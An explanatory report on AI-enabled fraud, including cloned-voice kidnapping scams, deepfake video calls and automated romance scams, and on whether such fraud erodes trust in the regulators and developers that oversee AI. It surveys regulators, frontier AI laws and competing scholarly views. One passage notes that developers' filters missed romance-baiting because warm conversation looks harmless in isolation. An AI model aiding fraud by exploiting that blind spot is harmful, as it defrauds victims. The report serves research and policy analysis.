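# AI-enabled fraud and public trust in the institutions that oversee AI

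## AI-enabled fraud, the bodies that oversee AI, and what trust and legitimacy mean

AI-enabled fraud is deception for gain in which artificial intelligence produces the voice, image, text or identity that misleads the victim, or handles part of the communication with the victim. Criminals have used it against parents, banks, business owners and people who believed they were hearing from the police. Besides causing financial losses, it may reduce public trust in institutions, including the regulators and companies responsible for AI.

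One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from a stranger. According to Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, the man told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When her daughter did not appear at the agreed grocery store, Del Mastro phoned her and learned that she had been at work all along. Arshad presents the use of AI to produce the voice as fact, but Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) describes it only as suspected. Victims can report that a voice sounded right, but they seldom know how the criminal made it.

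### The main kinds of AI-enabled fraud

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to make synthetic speech that sounds like them. It deceives people who know the voice, such as relatives, employees, or citizens who have heard an official speak. In early 2025, callers imitated Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked some of the country's richest business owners for money to free kidnapped journalists, Euronews (2025) reported. One of the business owners, the oilman Massimo Moratti, paid nearly a million euros. Investigators found the money in a Dutch bank account and froze it, according to ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025).

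Scammers also impersonate local police. In October 2026, a Florida sheriff said scammers had used a colleague's picture and a clone of his voice to leave a resident a voicemail. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, describes the case alongside a series of fake jury-duty and arrest-warrant calls in Georgia and Pennsylvania, though the reports from those states did not mention AI.

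A cloned voice is one form of deepfake, meaning audio, images or video made or altered with AI that show something that did not happen. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong at the engineering firm Arup paid out HK$200 million after a video call in which, Arshad recounts, every apparent colleague was a fake.

A synthetic identity is a fictitious person whom criminals assemble from real and invented details to pass identity checks, such as a bank's. The criminals may not need to call and frighten a victim. The lender usually discovers the fraud when the "customer" stops paying.

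In an automated scam, software writes the messages or holds the conversation, so a small crew can approach many strangers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which criminals build an emotional bond with someone online before asking for money. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims to learn whether criminal syndicates had the means and motive to automate that work with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

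Many of these schemes are impersonation scams, in which the criminal poses as an official, a company, a relative or a colleague. The British term authorised push payment (APP) fraud covers any fraud, with or without impersonation, in which criminals trick victims into sending the money themselves, as happened to Del Mastro.

Fraud victimisation means having been defrauded, not just having received an attempt or heard of one. *Social and psychological implications of fraud* (Low and Lally, 2024), a briefing for the UK Parliament, cites a survey of 4,492 adults in which 79% thought someone had tried to defraud them in the previous two years. Of those, 11% said the attempt had succeeded, or about 9% of the whole sample. Most people know this kind of crime as targets or bystanders, so any large effect on public trust would have to extend well beyond the people who lost money.

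### Who fights fraud and who oversees AI

Del Mastro's case went to the Martinez police, and no body that oversees AI had a duty to look at it. Fraud and AI have separate overseers. Those for AI, which are the public bodies that make or enforce rules on AI and the developers that police their own systems, are mostly newer.

| Field | Body | What it does | Reach over consumer fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
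| Fraud | Police, led nationally in England and Wales by the City of London Police | Take reports, investigate | Direct |
| Fraud | Consumer agencies, such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Sue impersonators, seek penalties | Direct |
| Fraud | Financial and telecoms regulators, such as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom | Monitor banks, phone companies and online services | Mostly indirect |
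| Fraud | Banks | Warn customers, reimburse victims | Direct, for their own customers |
| AI | EU AI Office | Supervises makers of general-purpose AI models | Slight |
| AI | UK AI Security Institute | Tests models, advises government | Research only |
| AI | California's Office of Emergency Services | Takes incident reports under the state law SB 53 | Only in a billion-dollar disaster |
| AI | New York's Department of Financial Services | Will run an AI office under the state's RAISE Act from January 2027 | As in California under that act; the department also regulates banks |
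| AI | Developers' misuse teams | Close accounts that break usage rules | Direct, on their own systems |

Even the bodies that fight fraud have less responsibility for it than the list suggests. Low and Lally noted in April 2024 that British regulators generally have no direct powers to prevent or reduce fraud, and that victims are more likely to tell their bank than the police or the national reporting service. Victims may therefore blame their bank first.

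The UK has linked the two fields most deliberately. When the government gave the AI Security Institute its present name in 2025, ministers listed fraud among the crimes it would study and announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry that leads the national response to fraud. The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes the team's methods: modelling how criminals might use AI, testing models, analysing anonymised usage data and having experts act as criminals.

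Researchers at the AI Security Institute worked with law enforcement and policy experts to test language models on romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*). The institute describes its job as testing leading systems before release, informing policymakers and advancing research. It does not issue fines or handle victims' complaints, and it counts as an overseer only because its findings inform the bodies that do.

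In the United States, the FTC, a consumer protection agency, both combats fraud and oversees AI companies, which are subject to its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices like any other company. Its Government and Business Impersonation Rule lets it sue impersonators and seek up to $53,088 per violation. Government Executive's *Scammers are making the government harder to trust*, a commentary by Caroline Melear of the R Street Institute, a think tank, credits the commission with a dozen enforcement actions and more than $70 million recovered in the two years after it finalised the rule. As finalised in 2024, the rule covered the impersonation of governments and businesses, so it applied to a scammer using AI to pose as a sheriff but not as a victim's daughter. The commission proposed that year to extend it to the impersonation of private individuals.

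New York's AI office will be part of its Department of Financial Services, which, as the National Law Review points out, already has a reputation for strictly enforcing cybersecurity rules on financial institutions. The same department could in principle question a bank about its defences against cloned voices and an AI developer about its models, though under different laws.

Developers have the most direct view of misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, forbid fraud in their terms of use and publish accounts of the scam operations they have shut down. But *Love, Lies, and Language Models* found that safeguards on commercial models missed romance-baiting because warm, supportive conversation is harmless when a filter examines it by itself.

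Companies that sell voice cloning are often much smaller than these developers, and some have weak safeguards of their own. The American consumer group Consumer Reports assessed six voice cloning products in March 2025. Arshad reports that four of them only required users to tick a box confirming that they had a legal right to clone the voice, with no technical check that the speaker had consented.

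### How far the frontier AI laws reach fraud

California and New York wrote their laws for "frontier" models, the ones trained with the most computation. Both set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and California's has been in force since January 2026.

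Both laws oblige large developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Fraud does appear in them, under its older legal name, theft by false pretense. For a fraud to count as a catastrophe, though, several conditions must hold together:

- A frontier model must contribute materially to the harm.
- A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or take more than $1 billion in property.
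- The model must have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

Del Mastro's loss meets none of the laws' criteria that can be checked. She lost $5,400, and a man was giving the orders. The tool used to produce the voice is unknown, but training a speech-cloning system generally takes far less computing power than the laws' threshold.

Much larger frauds also fall short of the threshold. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) quotes two people who said that in February 2026 criminals used a copy of a lawyer's voice to help take €95 million ($108 million) from Fideuram, an Italian private bank. The loss was about a ninth of the threshold, and people ran the scheme. Even the $920 million that Americans reported losing to government impersonators in all of 2025, a figure Melear takes from the FTC, would fall short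 if it were a single incident.

The laws are narrow by design. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to warn the public about the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies. The RAISE Act leaves every other legal duty in place, so ordinary fraud and consumer law still applies to developers and scammers. There is a reasonable case for this division, since police and other agencies already handled fraud, while nobody was responsible for large-scale AI disasters. But the new laws don't cover the makers of small voice-cloning tools, which are the tools most likely to be used in a call like Del Mastro's.

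European law is broader but no more focused on fraud. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024, and makers of the most capable ones must assess "systemic" risks to health, safety, rights or society. The act's code of practice singles out four of these: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not name consumer fraud. The act separately bans AI that uses deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause them significant harm, and this ban may cover some scams. It also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, which criminals are unlikely to do. National authorities are largely responsible for enforcing these provisions.

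### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Whether AI-enabled fraud affects how the public regards the bodies that oversee AI depends on what "trust" means. Generalised trust is the belief that most people can be trusted. Surveys usually measure it by asking whether they can be or whether one needs to be careful. Institutional trust is the belief that a given body is competent and intends to act properly. People often have one without the other. For example, someone may suspect every stranger who calls but trust the bank to correct a mistake.

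Trust in an institution also differs from confidence that a message is genuine. Melear worries that Americans who can no longer tell a genuine notice from the tax authority from a scam will stop responding to either. Their opinion of the tax authority might not change, since a person who hangs up on "the sheriff" may only doubt that the caller is the sheriff. The agency is harmed either way, but a survey about trust in the agency would not detect that harm, and a drop in answered calls does not by itself show that trust has fallen.

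A body is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whatever people think of it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has stressed the difference between trust and trustworthiness since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argues that the sensible aim is well-placed trust, which means trusting those who are honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand and not trusting those who aren't. Raising trust in general is no improvement if much of it goes to people who don't deserve it.

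The British Post Office was trusted without being trustworthy. For years courts and the public took its word while it prosecuted branch managers for shortfalls that its faulty Horizon software had produced. A public agency has the opposite problem when people delete its genuine texts as scams. By O'Neill's reasoning, losing trust is not always a harm. If AI fraud led people to distrust a voice-cloning company that checks consent with a tick-box, their judgment of it would become more accurate.

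Social scientists use "legitimacy" to mean a body's accepted right to make rules and decisions, which leads people to comply and cooperate without being forced. The psychologist Tom Tyler did much to establish this empirical sense of the word. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to obey the law, independently of any fear of punishment. Their view of legitimacy depended heavily on procedural justice, which means that an authority treats people fairly by listening to them, staying neutral, showing respect and explaining its decisions.

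One test of the new AI offices is whether they hear fraud victims, and they could fail it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let members of the public report incidents. Officials must review reports from developers, but they can choose whether to review those from the public.

For political philosophers, legitimacy depends on whether a body really has the right to rule, for example because an elected legislature gave it a mandate and courts can check it. People can accept a body's authority without its having that right. A developer's misuse team may close accounts for years without anyone disputing its right to do so, and so be legitimate in Tyler's sense, although no voter or parliament gave it authority over what people may say to a machine. New York's AI office has a full legal mandate, but the public has not yet formed a view of it.

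Legitimacy is also separate from trust. Many people think their tax office is incompetent but still accept its right to tax them. Many shoppers trust Consumer Reports, but it has no right to give anyone orders.

### Four links from fraud to oversight

AI-enabled fraud can weaken the oversight of AI through public trust only if four causal links all hold. Researchers in different fields have studied these links, mostly one at a time, and almost no study measures all four together.

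1. Fraud lowers trust. People who lose money come to trust others, or institutions, less than they did. A plain comparison of victims with everyone else can mislead, because Low and Lally list a trusting disposition among the factors that may raise the risk of being defrauded. If victims began with more trust than average, they could lose a good deal of it and still look ordinary afterwards.

2. The loss spreads beyond victims. This is spillover: a loss of trust among people who were not themselves defrauded, or in bodies that were not involved. It could travel through news reports, through relatives' stories or through the many failed attempts that people receive.

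3. The loss attaches to AI's overseers. People have to see the fraud as an AI problem, and then hold a particular regulator or company responsible for it. Blame need not follow the legal map, and someone may blame an AI regulator that has no power over voice cloning, or a famous chatbot company whose product played no part. This link can also form without the first two, since a person may fault the company that sold the cloning tool while trusting neighbours and police as before.

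4. Lower trust weakens legitimacy. People who think less of an AI regulator must also become less willing to accept its decisions or cooperate with it. The rules of these bodies bind companies far more than private citizens, so any such change would show less in everyday obedience than in whether people report incidents, accept a regulator's word that a system is safe, and vote for those who would keep it or abolish it.

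## Four views of what AI fraud does to trust in overseers

Writers on fraud and deepfakes disagree about how AI-enabled fraud affects trust in public authorities. One group expects trust to erode, because people who receive enough fakes stop believing genuine officials. Criminologists and psychologists who study victims think the effect depends on how the authorities respond. Several communication researchers think the public is resilient, and that politics and the economy affect trust far more than anything AI produces. A philosopher and four economists give reasons to think that some distrust is deserved, or even useful.

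Almost none of these writers had AI regulators in mind. Caroline Melear writes about US federal agencies, Tom Tyler about police and courts, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay about elections, and the economists about business regulation. Applying their arguments to the EU AI Office or to a developer's misuse team is an inference they did not make.

### Erosion: people stop believing genuine officials

In September 2026 Melear made the case for US federal agencies in Government Executive. Her reasoning has four steps:

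1. Criminals pose as bodies that people obey, such as a toll authority or the tax service, because fear of a penalty makes people act quickly.
2. AI makes the pose more convincing. The FBI has warned about AI-generated voice messages that imitate senior US officials, and Melear expects the technique to become cheaper and better.
3. After many such messages from many scammers, people can't tell which are real, and a lot of them stop answering.
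4. An agency whose calls and notices go unanswered finds it harder to do its job.

By this reasoning, scams weaken trust in government even among people who never pay a scammer. Melear adds that no FTC fine could restore that trust.

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara explains why ignoring genuine messages could be reasonable. A familiar voice, plausible paperwork or an online persona with a long history used to count as proof because each was hard to fake. AI has made them easy to fake, so they now prove less, even when they are genuine.

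A made-up example shows how large the change can be. Suppose half of the calls claiming to come from a sheriff's office are genuine, and genuine calls always sound right. If only one fake in ten sounded right before voice cloning, a call that sounded right had about a 91% chance of being genuine. If cloning raises that to nine fakes in ten, the chance falls to about 53%, even though nobody's opinion of the sheriff has changed.

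Ferrara expects a growing "epistemic tax", the extra effort and money needed to establish who said what. He also describes two ways a society can fail to cope: credulity, in which people believe convincing fakes, and cynicism, in which they believe nothing, including the truth. Fraud victims show credulity, and Melear's unanswered calls show a mild form of cynicism.

Some security specialists recommend a controlled form of the same doubt. In *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, Xavier (2025) argues that trust, once an asset, has become a weakness that criminals exploit, and that companies should therefore treat every voice and face as unproven until someone confirms the request through a separate channel.

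The best-known argument on this side predates today's tools. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted that faked recordings would erode trust in institutions, especially where many people already distrusted them. Their examples are fakes that show officials behaving badly, such as FBI agents plotting against a member of the president's family. A scammer who imitates a sheriff instead exploits people's respect for sheriffs, and damages trust in the real sheriff only later, if people who hear of the scam begin to doubt him or his calls.

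Another idea in the same article, the "liar's dividend", applies to fraud more directly. It is the advantage liars gain when deepfakes lead people to doubt something true. A politician recorded taking a bribe can claim the recording is fake, and listeners who know how good fakes have become cannot rule that out. Chesney and Citron point out that the dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. Campaigns that teach people to suspect cloned voices could therefore also make real recordings easier to deny.

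This could hurt the oversight of AI in particular. Suppose an employee of an AI developer gives a regulator a genuine recording of managers agreeing to skip a safety test, and the managers call it synthetic. The regulator must then authenticate the recording before acting on it, and part of the public may never accept the result.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that warnings and repeated scams make people doubt everything equally. Some warnings are more precise. Melear describes "Never Ever", a campaign in which the US Department of Health and Human Services tells older people that the government will never demand payment by gift card, wire transfer, cryptocurrency or payment app. Anyone who remembers that rule can reject a fake demand without deciding whether the voice is real, and can still answer a genuine call.

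The erosion view depends on its second step, the spread of distrust beyond victims. For the view to hold, people who never lost money must come to doubt the agencies whose names appear on messages, as well as the messages themselves. Otherwise the agencies have a communications problem, which better channels might solve.

### Response: what counts is how authorities treat people

Tyler's work on procedural justice leads to a more hopeful conclusion. In an interview with the University of Virginia School of Law, he said the field's founders thought that people in a dispute mainly wanted to control how their case was presented and would leave the decision to a third party. Later research gave more weight to what he calls relational concerns, such as respect, dignity and the belief that an authority is sincere and means well. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* draws on interviews with 652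 people who had recently dealt with the police or courts. Their judgment of the procedure's fairness had a major influence on what they thought of the authorities afterwards.

*The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support* describes the main rival, an instrumental model in which the police earn legitimacy by fighting crime effectively. The difference matters for fraud because the criminal is often abroad and the money is often gone. If people judge the police by results, most fraud cases will count against them, but a detective who never finds the scammer can still keep the victim's trust if people judge the police by fairness.

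On this view, fraud victims tend to blame the criminal, who is a stranger, or themselves. Their opinion of the police, the bank or the regulator depends on what happens when they ask for help. They have little reason to think worse of the authorities if an official listens, explains the options and puts right what can be put right, but an official who blames them or passes them on to someone else damages their trust in a way the fraud alone would not have.

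Criminologists have described the second outcome in detail. *The reporting experiences and support needs of victims of online fraud* (Cross, Richards and Smith, 2016) is based on interviews with 80 Australians who had each lost at least A$10,000. Many had gone from state police to federal police to consumer agencies and back, a pattern that the British criminologist Mark Button and his co-authors had called a merry-go-round. An official told one man who had lost $20,000 in an investment fraud, "But you gave it away sir". Interviewees felt that this kind of treatment was almost as damaging as the fraud.

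A few of the victims interviewed in Australia had met someone who listened when they reported the crime. Their cases ended no better than the others', but they remembered reporting it quite differently. This is the strongest support for Tyler's side in the interviews. However, it comes from a few volunteers, and the researchers asked about the experience of reporting and did not measure trust.

Many of the Australians were also ashamed and blamed themselves. Self-blame may protect institutions for a time, since people who think they were foolish have less reason to ask why a regulator let the scam happen. An official who also blames victims could turn some of that shame into anger at the authorities.

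Supporters of this view differ on how much courtesy can achieve without money. Button, Lewis and Tapley, in *A better deal for fraud victims* (2009), collected the experiences of about 800 victims in Britain. They found that 83% thought a sympathetic response very important, but more than 90% said the same about getting their money back and about hearing how their case was going. Later UK government research found that empathy, a prompt reply and the outcome, which mostly meant compensation, influenced how satisfied victims were with reporting. In a modest version of the response view, kindness and clear information are enough to preserve trust. In a more expensive version, somebody must repay the loss, and Britain's rules on reimbursing victims of APP fraud provide a test of that version.

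Button and colleagues also found that satisfaction varied between agencies. On a seven-point scale, 72% of those who had dealt with the City of London Police rated it five or more, against 43% for other police forces. This is consistent with the idea that an agency's response shapes people's judgment of it, but the two groups may have brought different kinds of cases. Cooperating agencies supplied the names for the study, which left some kinds of victims under-represented.

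Melear and Tyler give different advice to governments that want to protect trust. Melear wants firm enforcement against scammers and more legal responsibility for the telecoms companies that connect their calls. Tyler and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing*, write that legal authorities spent decades trying to secure compliance mainly through sanctions without solving the problem of public trust. O'Brien and Tyler (2020), in *Rebuilding trust between police & communities through procedural justice & reconciliation*, draw on research into reconciliation as well as fair treatment for places where distrust is old and deep.

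On this view, AI regulators would start at a disadvantage. Cross (2018), in *Expectations vs reality*, traces much of the bad experience of reporting to misunderstanding. In the earlier interviews, victims expected the Australian consumer agency's Scamwatch service to investigate, and one learned only on the phone that it did not follow up individual cases. An AI office that takes reports from the public but has no power over ordinary scams could easily raise the same false hope, and for most victims it would be one more agency that refers them elsewhere.

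The response view depends on its first link, the loss of trust among people who lose money. Its supporters have to show that this loss of trust comes mostly from how the case is handled and can be avoided. They can explain less about everyone else, and good treatment cannot directly change the minds of victims who never contact an agency. Melear cites a Gallup survey in which only about 13% of scam victims had told a federal agency what happened, and almost two in three did not know where they could report a scam. Melear also reports that scammers now pose as FBI employees to approach people whom other scammers have already robbed, so a victim may have good reason to hang up on a real official who could have restored their trust.

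### Resilience: the effects are small and other things matter more

Simon and Altay are prominent critics of alarm about AI fakes. With the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, they argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay concluded in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) that the predicted disruption had not happened.

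Simon and Altay argue that party loyalty, social class, group identity and personal experience shape people's political attitudes, and that most single messages change those attitudes very little. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in US general elections, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on the choice of candidate. They reason that AI-made content is unlikely to sway voters much more than professional campaigns with billions of dollars do.

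The 2023 paper had already answered the objection that AI would make fakes better and more personal. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, higher quality can conflict with a propagandist's other aims, such as looking authentic, and personalised messages have limited effects partly because most recipients ignore them.

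Simon and Altay also try to explain why so many people believe the opposite. People tend to think others are easier to fool than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect, so they worry that the public will be deceived. Simon and Altay also place the debate over AI and elections in what the psychologist Amy Orben has described as a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which institutions and the public overreact to each new technology.

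None of this was about fraud, and part of it does not apply there. A political campaign fails if it persuades only one person in ten thousand, but a scammer with an automated caller can profit at that rate. Fraud losses can therefore be enormous even if the average effect on persuasion is tiny.

The argument applies better to trust, where averages do matter. Gallup estimated that 15 million Americans, about 6% of adults, lost money to a scam in 2025. If one in five of them went from trusting a regulator to distrusting it, the share of adults who trust it would fall by about 1.2 percentage points, too little for a typical poll of a thousand people to distinguish from chance. A change of government or a recession could easily hide the drop. The paper on legitimacy in policing notes that studies of political leaders commonly treat public support as a judgment of how those leaders handle economic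 and social problems, and fraud is only one such problem.

That estimate depends on the effect fading. If victims never recovered their trust, 15 million new victims a year would produce a decline visible in polls within several years. The estimate also leaves out the other 94%. Simon and Altay answer the suggestion that repeated exposure wears people down by citing an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. But someone who ignores a fake toll notice learns at first hand that messages about tolls are often fake, even without absorbing the notice's content. Simon and Altay themselves cite research showing that people give more weight to their own experience than to what others tell them.

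Simon and Altay also cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries to show that the public is not gullible. It found that people are good at recognising false news and, if they err, tend to be too sceptical of true news. That scepticism could also support the worry, shared by Melear and by Chesney and Citron, that people will stop believing things that are true. But it would be evidence of eroding trust only if it had grown with AI, and a single average across many studies cannot show whether it has.

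The erosion and resilience views thus disagree mostly about how large and lasting the effect is at the second link. Simon and Altay accept that AI could contribute to an erosion of trust in democratic processes, but they think it receives disproportionate attention, which distracts from older threats such as obstacles to voting and attacks on journalists. A persistent fall in trust among people who had received many scam attempts but lost nothing, with party and income held constant, would be strong evidence against their view.

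### Useful distrust: some of the lost trust was undeserved

Onora O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness raises the question of whether the trust that fraud destroys was deserved. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gives an example of misplaced trust, the professional investors who entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She also describes parents who made the opposite mistake when they refused the measles vaccine and exposed children to the disease, which was more dangerous than the vaccine.

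By this reasoning, a wave of fraud can improve people's judgment by revealing weaknesses that few customers had thought about, such as some voice-cloning companies' reliance on a tick-box as their only check. It would also improve people's judgment of a regulator that wrongly claimed to have the problem under control.

O'Neill is also sceptical of surveys as evidence that trust has fallen. In her 2002 Reith Lectures (*Without Trust We Cannot Stand*), she observes that people tell pollsters they distrust all sorts of institutions but go on relying on them. For example, people who say they distrust the police still call them when there is trouble. She regards such answers as evidence of a "culture of suspicion", and would rather look at what people do when they have alternatives.

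O'Neill's test works for banks and chatbot companies, since customers can leave, but it works badly for public regulators, because nobody can opt out of the EU AI Office and choose another. She accepts that where people have no choice, their conduct is poor evidence of either trust or distrust. Researchers who want to know whether fraud has damaged an AI regulator's standing would have to rely heavily on survey answers, which O'Neill considers weak evidence, or find indirect signs such as whether people bother to report incidents.

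Four economists supply a different argument for the usefulness of distrust. Aghion, Algan, Cahuc and Shleifer (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, asked why people in countries with bad governments often want more government intervention. Their answer is that people who expect businesses to cheat prefer an official in the way, even one whom they think corrupt, to no control at all. The argument has three premises when someone applies it to AI:

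- AI-enabled fraud leads people to expect more harm from companies and strangers.
- People who expect harm from others want the state to restrain them.
- They want this even when they have a low opinion of the state.

If all three hold, fraud could lower trust and strengthen support for AI rules at the same time. The economists' evidence, which comes mostly from surveys in dozens of countries, concerns business regulation in general and the state's role in the economy.

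O'Neill only partly agrees with the economists. She doubts that more control produces more trust. In her account, Britain spent decades adding audits, targets and complaints procedures while polls showed falling trust, and she suspects that much of this accountability was of the wrong kind. People need evidence that a non-expert can use to judge whether an institution is honest, competent and reliable, and long technical reports seldom supply it. A developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risk would probably not give that evidence to a parent who wants to know whether a voice-cloning service checks consent.

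In Aghion and his co-authors' model, regulation in turn discourages trust from forming, so a society can settle into heavy regulation, corruption and mutual suspicion. Distrust that produces a new AI law helps those who want the law, but it may leave everyone else worse off.

The useful-distrust view depends on the fourth link, where lower trust is usually expected to weaken legitimacy, and it expects the opposite. The main problem with this view is that people can want rules without accepting a particular rule-maker. A voter may demand strict AI laws and still refuse to believe a regulator that declares a system safe, or decline to send it a report. Support for legislation would then rise while the cooperation that enforcement depends on fell.

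### Where the four views conflict

None of the four groups explains the third link, how fraud affects trust in the overseers of AI. Melear's readers may blame the tax service or the phone company, and Cross's victims blame the police. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant compared holding AI governance bodies responsible for AI risks to holding judges responsible for crime. The comparison fits a regulator that only applies the law, but it fits a developer less well, because a developer makes the tool and also polices its use.

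The same survey result can fit several of these views. Melear reports that 82% of Americans told Gallup that the government was doing too little to prevent scams. She could read this as a sign of failing confidence, Tyler as a complaint about how the authorities respond, and Aghion and his co-authors as a demand for more regulation. Simon and Altay could add that it is easy to agree with a pollster that the government should do more about a crime. Only a study that also measured trust, contact with the authorities and support for particular rules could distinguish these readings.

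Some of the views can be true together. Good treatment might preserve victims' trust, as Tyler would expect, while the general public hardly changes its mind, as Simon and Altay would expect. The table lists the points on which at least two views conflict.

| Point in dispute | Erosion | Response | Resilience | Useful distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause of any lost trust | Fakes that people cannot tell from genuine messages | Poor treatment of victims | Politics and the economy, with fraud a minor factor | Evidence that a body did not deserve trust |
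| Effect on people who lost no money | Large, through repeated fake messages | Depends on what they hear about the authorities' conduct | Small and temporary | Shown by what they do more than by what they tell pollsters |
| Whether less trust is harmful | Yes | Yes, and often avoidable | Little harm, because the change is small | Only if the body deserved the trust |
| Best remedy | Enforcement and channels that criminals cannot copy | Fair treatment, clear information and perhaps repayment | Attention to larger threats | Overseers that deserve trust and give the public usable evidence of it |
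| Effect on the legitimacy of AI oversight | Weakens it | Depends on whether overseers treat people fairly | Barely changes it | May increase support for rules |
| Finding that would count most against the view | People ignore official calls but trust the agencies as before | Victims lose just as much trust when officials treat them well | Trust falls and stays low among people who only received scam attempts | People who lose trust also stop supporting AI rules |

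## How much AI adds to fraud

Fraud was common long before criminals could clone a voice, so the erosion view holds only if AI makes fraud more common, more convincing or more damaging to trust than it would otherwise be. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that cloned voices often fool people. It is harder to establish whether AI has made fraud more common, because victims seldom know which tools the criminal used.

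### How many people lose money

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) gives the most detailed recent picture of fraud in the United States. Gallup produced it with the Stop Scams Alliance, a group of technology, telecoms and finance companies. In January and February 2026, it surveyed 5,173 adults by web or post. They came from a panel that Gallup recruits mainly by random telephone dialling, so the results should represent the adult population. Gallup told respondents to count a scam only if someone had deceived the victim into losing money, which leaves out most identity theft and stolen card numbers.

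In 2025, 6% of adults lost money to a scam, and another 4% lived with someone who had. Almost a quarter had lost money to a scam at some point in adult life. Scam attempts were far more common, with 41% of adults saying they received at least one a day. According to *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026), Gallup found no difference in victimization by age, but it found higher rates among people without a bachelor's degree (7%, against 4% of graduates) and among Black and Hispanic adults (8% and 9%, against 5% of white adults).

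The median loss was $500, and half of victims lost between $125 and $2,000, but a few lost tens of thousands. To estimate that Americans lost $68 billion in total, Gallup multiplied the share of adults who had been victims by the adult population and by the average loss of $4,371. A few large losses can change that average substantially, so the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Gallup asked only about each household's costliest scam, so the estimate omits any others.

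Two-thirds of victims recovered none of the money, and 46% of people in affected households described the financial hardship as moderate or severe. Most victims told somebody, including a bank in 55% of cases and state or local police in 18%, but only 13% told the FTC or federal law enforcement. Of those who reported the scam, 53% were dissatisfied with the outcome and 30% were satisfied. Of those who did not report it, 75% thought reporting would not help them get the money back.

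Most adults (82%) thought the government was doing too little to prevent scams, including 87% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans. That total combines the 37% who chose "definitely too little" and the 45% who chose "probably". The survey's funders included JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta, which have a stake in how the public divides the blame because scam messages and payments pass through services like theirs.

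### How much of it involves AI

The police figures are lower than Gallup's, and AI accounts for a small part of them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. For the first time, the FBI separately counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364 of them (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses).

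The FBI's total is less than a third of Gallup's estimate, and the FTC's is smaller still, at $16 billion in fiscal year 2025. Even the bottom of Gallup's range is well above both. The agencies count only losses reported to them, which explains much of the gap, but the totals also cover different things. The FBI's total includes business losses and losses from crimes such as extortion and harassment, which need not involve fraud.

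Dividing the FBI's AI-related figures by its totals for each type of crime gives the shares in this table.

| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related | AI share of complaints | All losses | AI-related losses | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake jobs and job applicants | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | $363 million | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
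| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | $2.13 billion | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Impersonation of government | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests to firms) | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
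| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud made up 71% of the AI-related losses. Calls in which a relative seems to be in distress, like the one Deborah Del Mastro received, get some of the most news attention of any AI fraud, but they cost victims a little over $5 million, a tiny part of the total.

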